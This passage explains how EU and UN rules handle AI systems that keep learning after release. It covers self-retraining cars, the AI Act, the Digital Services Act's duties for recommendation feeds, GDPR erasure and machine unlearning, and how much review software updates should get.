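A car that retrains itself is hard to get approved, even though it isn't banned. EU rules require the software's identification to change whenever a new version alters an approved function. If 50,000 cars each retrained their driving models overnight, there could be 50,000 different versions, and neither the maker nor the authority could test them all.

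A UN working document on artificial intelligence, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, states that regulated safety systems do not currently train in the field, and that retraining creates a new version which needs fresh validation and a controlled update under Regulation 156. The document is still a draft and is not law.

Stored preferences, such as a parking memory with a fixed list of permitted choices, are probably easier to approve than a memory that could gradually change following distance or speed. The authority could assess all of the parking choices in advance.

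### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) explicitly covers systems that keep learning after release, but its main provisions on them apply only to those it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires developers of these high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. A hiring system, for example, might favour applicants from one university, then learn from the resulting hires that this university produces the best candidates.

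Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass an assessment before release and again after any substantial modification. Changes that the developer of a learning system described in advance do not count as substantial modifications if they were part of the original assessment and its technical documents. For example, the developer of a hiring system might specify monthly retraining on the same types of data, with minimum scores for accuracy and fairness. Adding applicants' social media posts to the data later would fall outside that plan.

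These articles do not apply directly to cars, because the AI Act leaves vehicles to their own approval laws. When the Commission writes future rules for AI safety components in vehicles, it must take the Act's technical requirements into account. These requirements include Article 15 but not the assessment procedure in Article 43.

Ordinary recommendation engines for videos, posts or products are not on the list of high-risk uses. The European Parliament had proposed adding those of the largest social media platforms, but the final law left them out. A system that targets job advertisements can still fall within the employment category.

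The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) applies directly to feeds and has been fully in force since February 2024. Online platforms, except small companies, must explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests.

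These large services must assess at least once a year whether their systems, including their recommendation engines, create serious risks, such as to elections, children or public health. They must reduce the risks they find and undergo an independent audit every year. They must also assess the risks again before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on them.

The law does not require approval for each new model. A service that updates its model every minute makes more than 500,000 updates between annual audits, so an auditor has to examine the company's controls rather than each version. Routine retraining probably does not trigger a new risk assessment, even though it could change people's feeds more than adding a button would.

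A feed without profiling can still have a feedback loop. For example, it could rank videos by overall popularity and learn from everyone's clicks. A chronological feed avoids that, but it can still show posts from accounts that an algorithm once led the user to follow.

### Deleting a record and its effect

Recommendation engines and cars both store information about identifiable people. A viewing history can reveal someone's interests, and a recording of a driver taking over from the car can show where the driver lives and who was walking past. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to have a lawful reason for using such data and to keep it no longer than necessary for a specified purpose. It sets no fixed time limit, so each company must justify its own. A company might justify keeping a record of a click for weeks to match it to a later purchase, but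 not indefinitely.

In many circumstances, people can also ask for their data to be erased. Deleting a stored preference is enough if the model only reads it as input, but deleting a training record doesn't change the parameters the model learned from it. In the toy recommendation model, the video's embedding would stay where the viewer's click had moved it.

The company can delete the viewer's own embedding, because it represents only her. Undoing her effect on shared parameters is harder. Subtracting the original adjustment would not remove her effect exactly, because later updates started from the changed values.

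Retraining a model from scratch without a deleted record removes that record's direct influence. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training chapter on AI systems that process personal data, describes a common arrangement in which organisations fully retrain once a month or once a year and make smaller updates in between. With yearly retraining, a deleted record could keep affecting the model for up to a year. If the new model also learned from the old model's predictions, some indirect influence could remain after retraining.

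Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of particular examples without full retraining. Influence functions, which Ding and colleagues used to correct for late purchases, can estimate that effect, but only approximately. The chapter cites the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, as advising organisations to consider techniques for removing or suppressing personal data in trained models, even though this is technically difficult. If someone can extract personal data from a model, the model itself may be subject to data-protection law. This risk is clear for an embedding tied to one user, but much less clear for one click among the billions used to train the dense weights.

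Erasing a person's data can also conflict with the safeguards. Replaying old examples could train the model on a deleted record again, and a rollback could restore a version that had learned from it. A company therefore needs to track which saved models used which data, and apply deletions to backups and test sets as well as the main log. Keeping everything forever would make failures easier to investigate but would expose much more personal information.

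### Stricter limits or faster fixes

The case for stricter limits is strongest for cars, because other road users face the risk without having chosen the software. Makers also know much more about each update than authorities do, and a rare fault can injure people before it shows up in crash figures. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the new UN rules as the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

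A regulator could keep its own secret test scenes, require independent checks of every retrained driving model, and prohibit training inside customers' cars. It could also set a minimum time between major releases so that each version builds up a useful record, but this delay could leave drivers with a known fault for longer.

Slow approval of an update can cause more injuries than it prevents. Suppose a fault injures ten people a month, and an update would prevent eight of those injuries. A one-month review would then allow eight preventable injuries. Suppose also that 5% of updates contain a hidden fault that injures 20 people a month. If monitoring catches such a fault after two weeks, releasing an update immediately adds an average of 0.5 injuries, so the review does more harm than good. If the fault would go unnoticed for a year, the average is 12, and the review is worthwhile if it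 catches more than two-thirds of hidden faults.

The right amount of review depends on how likely a mistake is and how quickly a company can detect and reverse it. Waymo installed its school-bus fix before it filed the recall, which got the software to its cars sooner. But the cars committed more violations afterward, which shows why an authority still needs to check whether a quick fix has worked.

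A reasonable compromise is to let makers quickly disable a dangerous function, as Tesla did with programmed rolling stops, and to require more evidence before they add abilities or retrain the whole driving model. Even a restriction needs some testing, because a car that brakes more readily may be hit from behind. In a paper submitted to a UN group in October 2026, the Netherlands supported overseeing a system throughout its life without requiring a new approval for every model update, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That would speed up repairs, but it would be safe only if authorities could see the results for each version and stop a bad release quickly.
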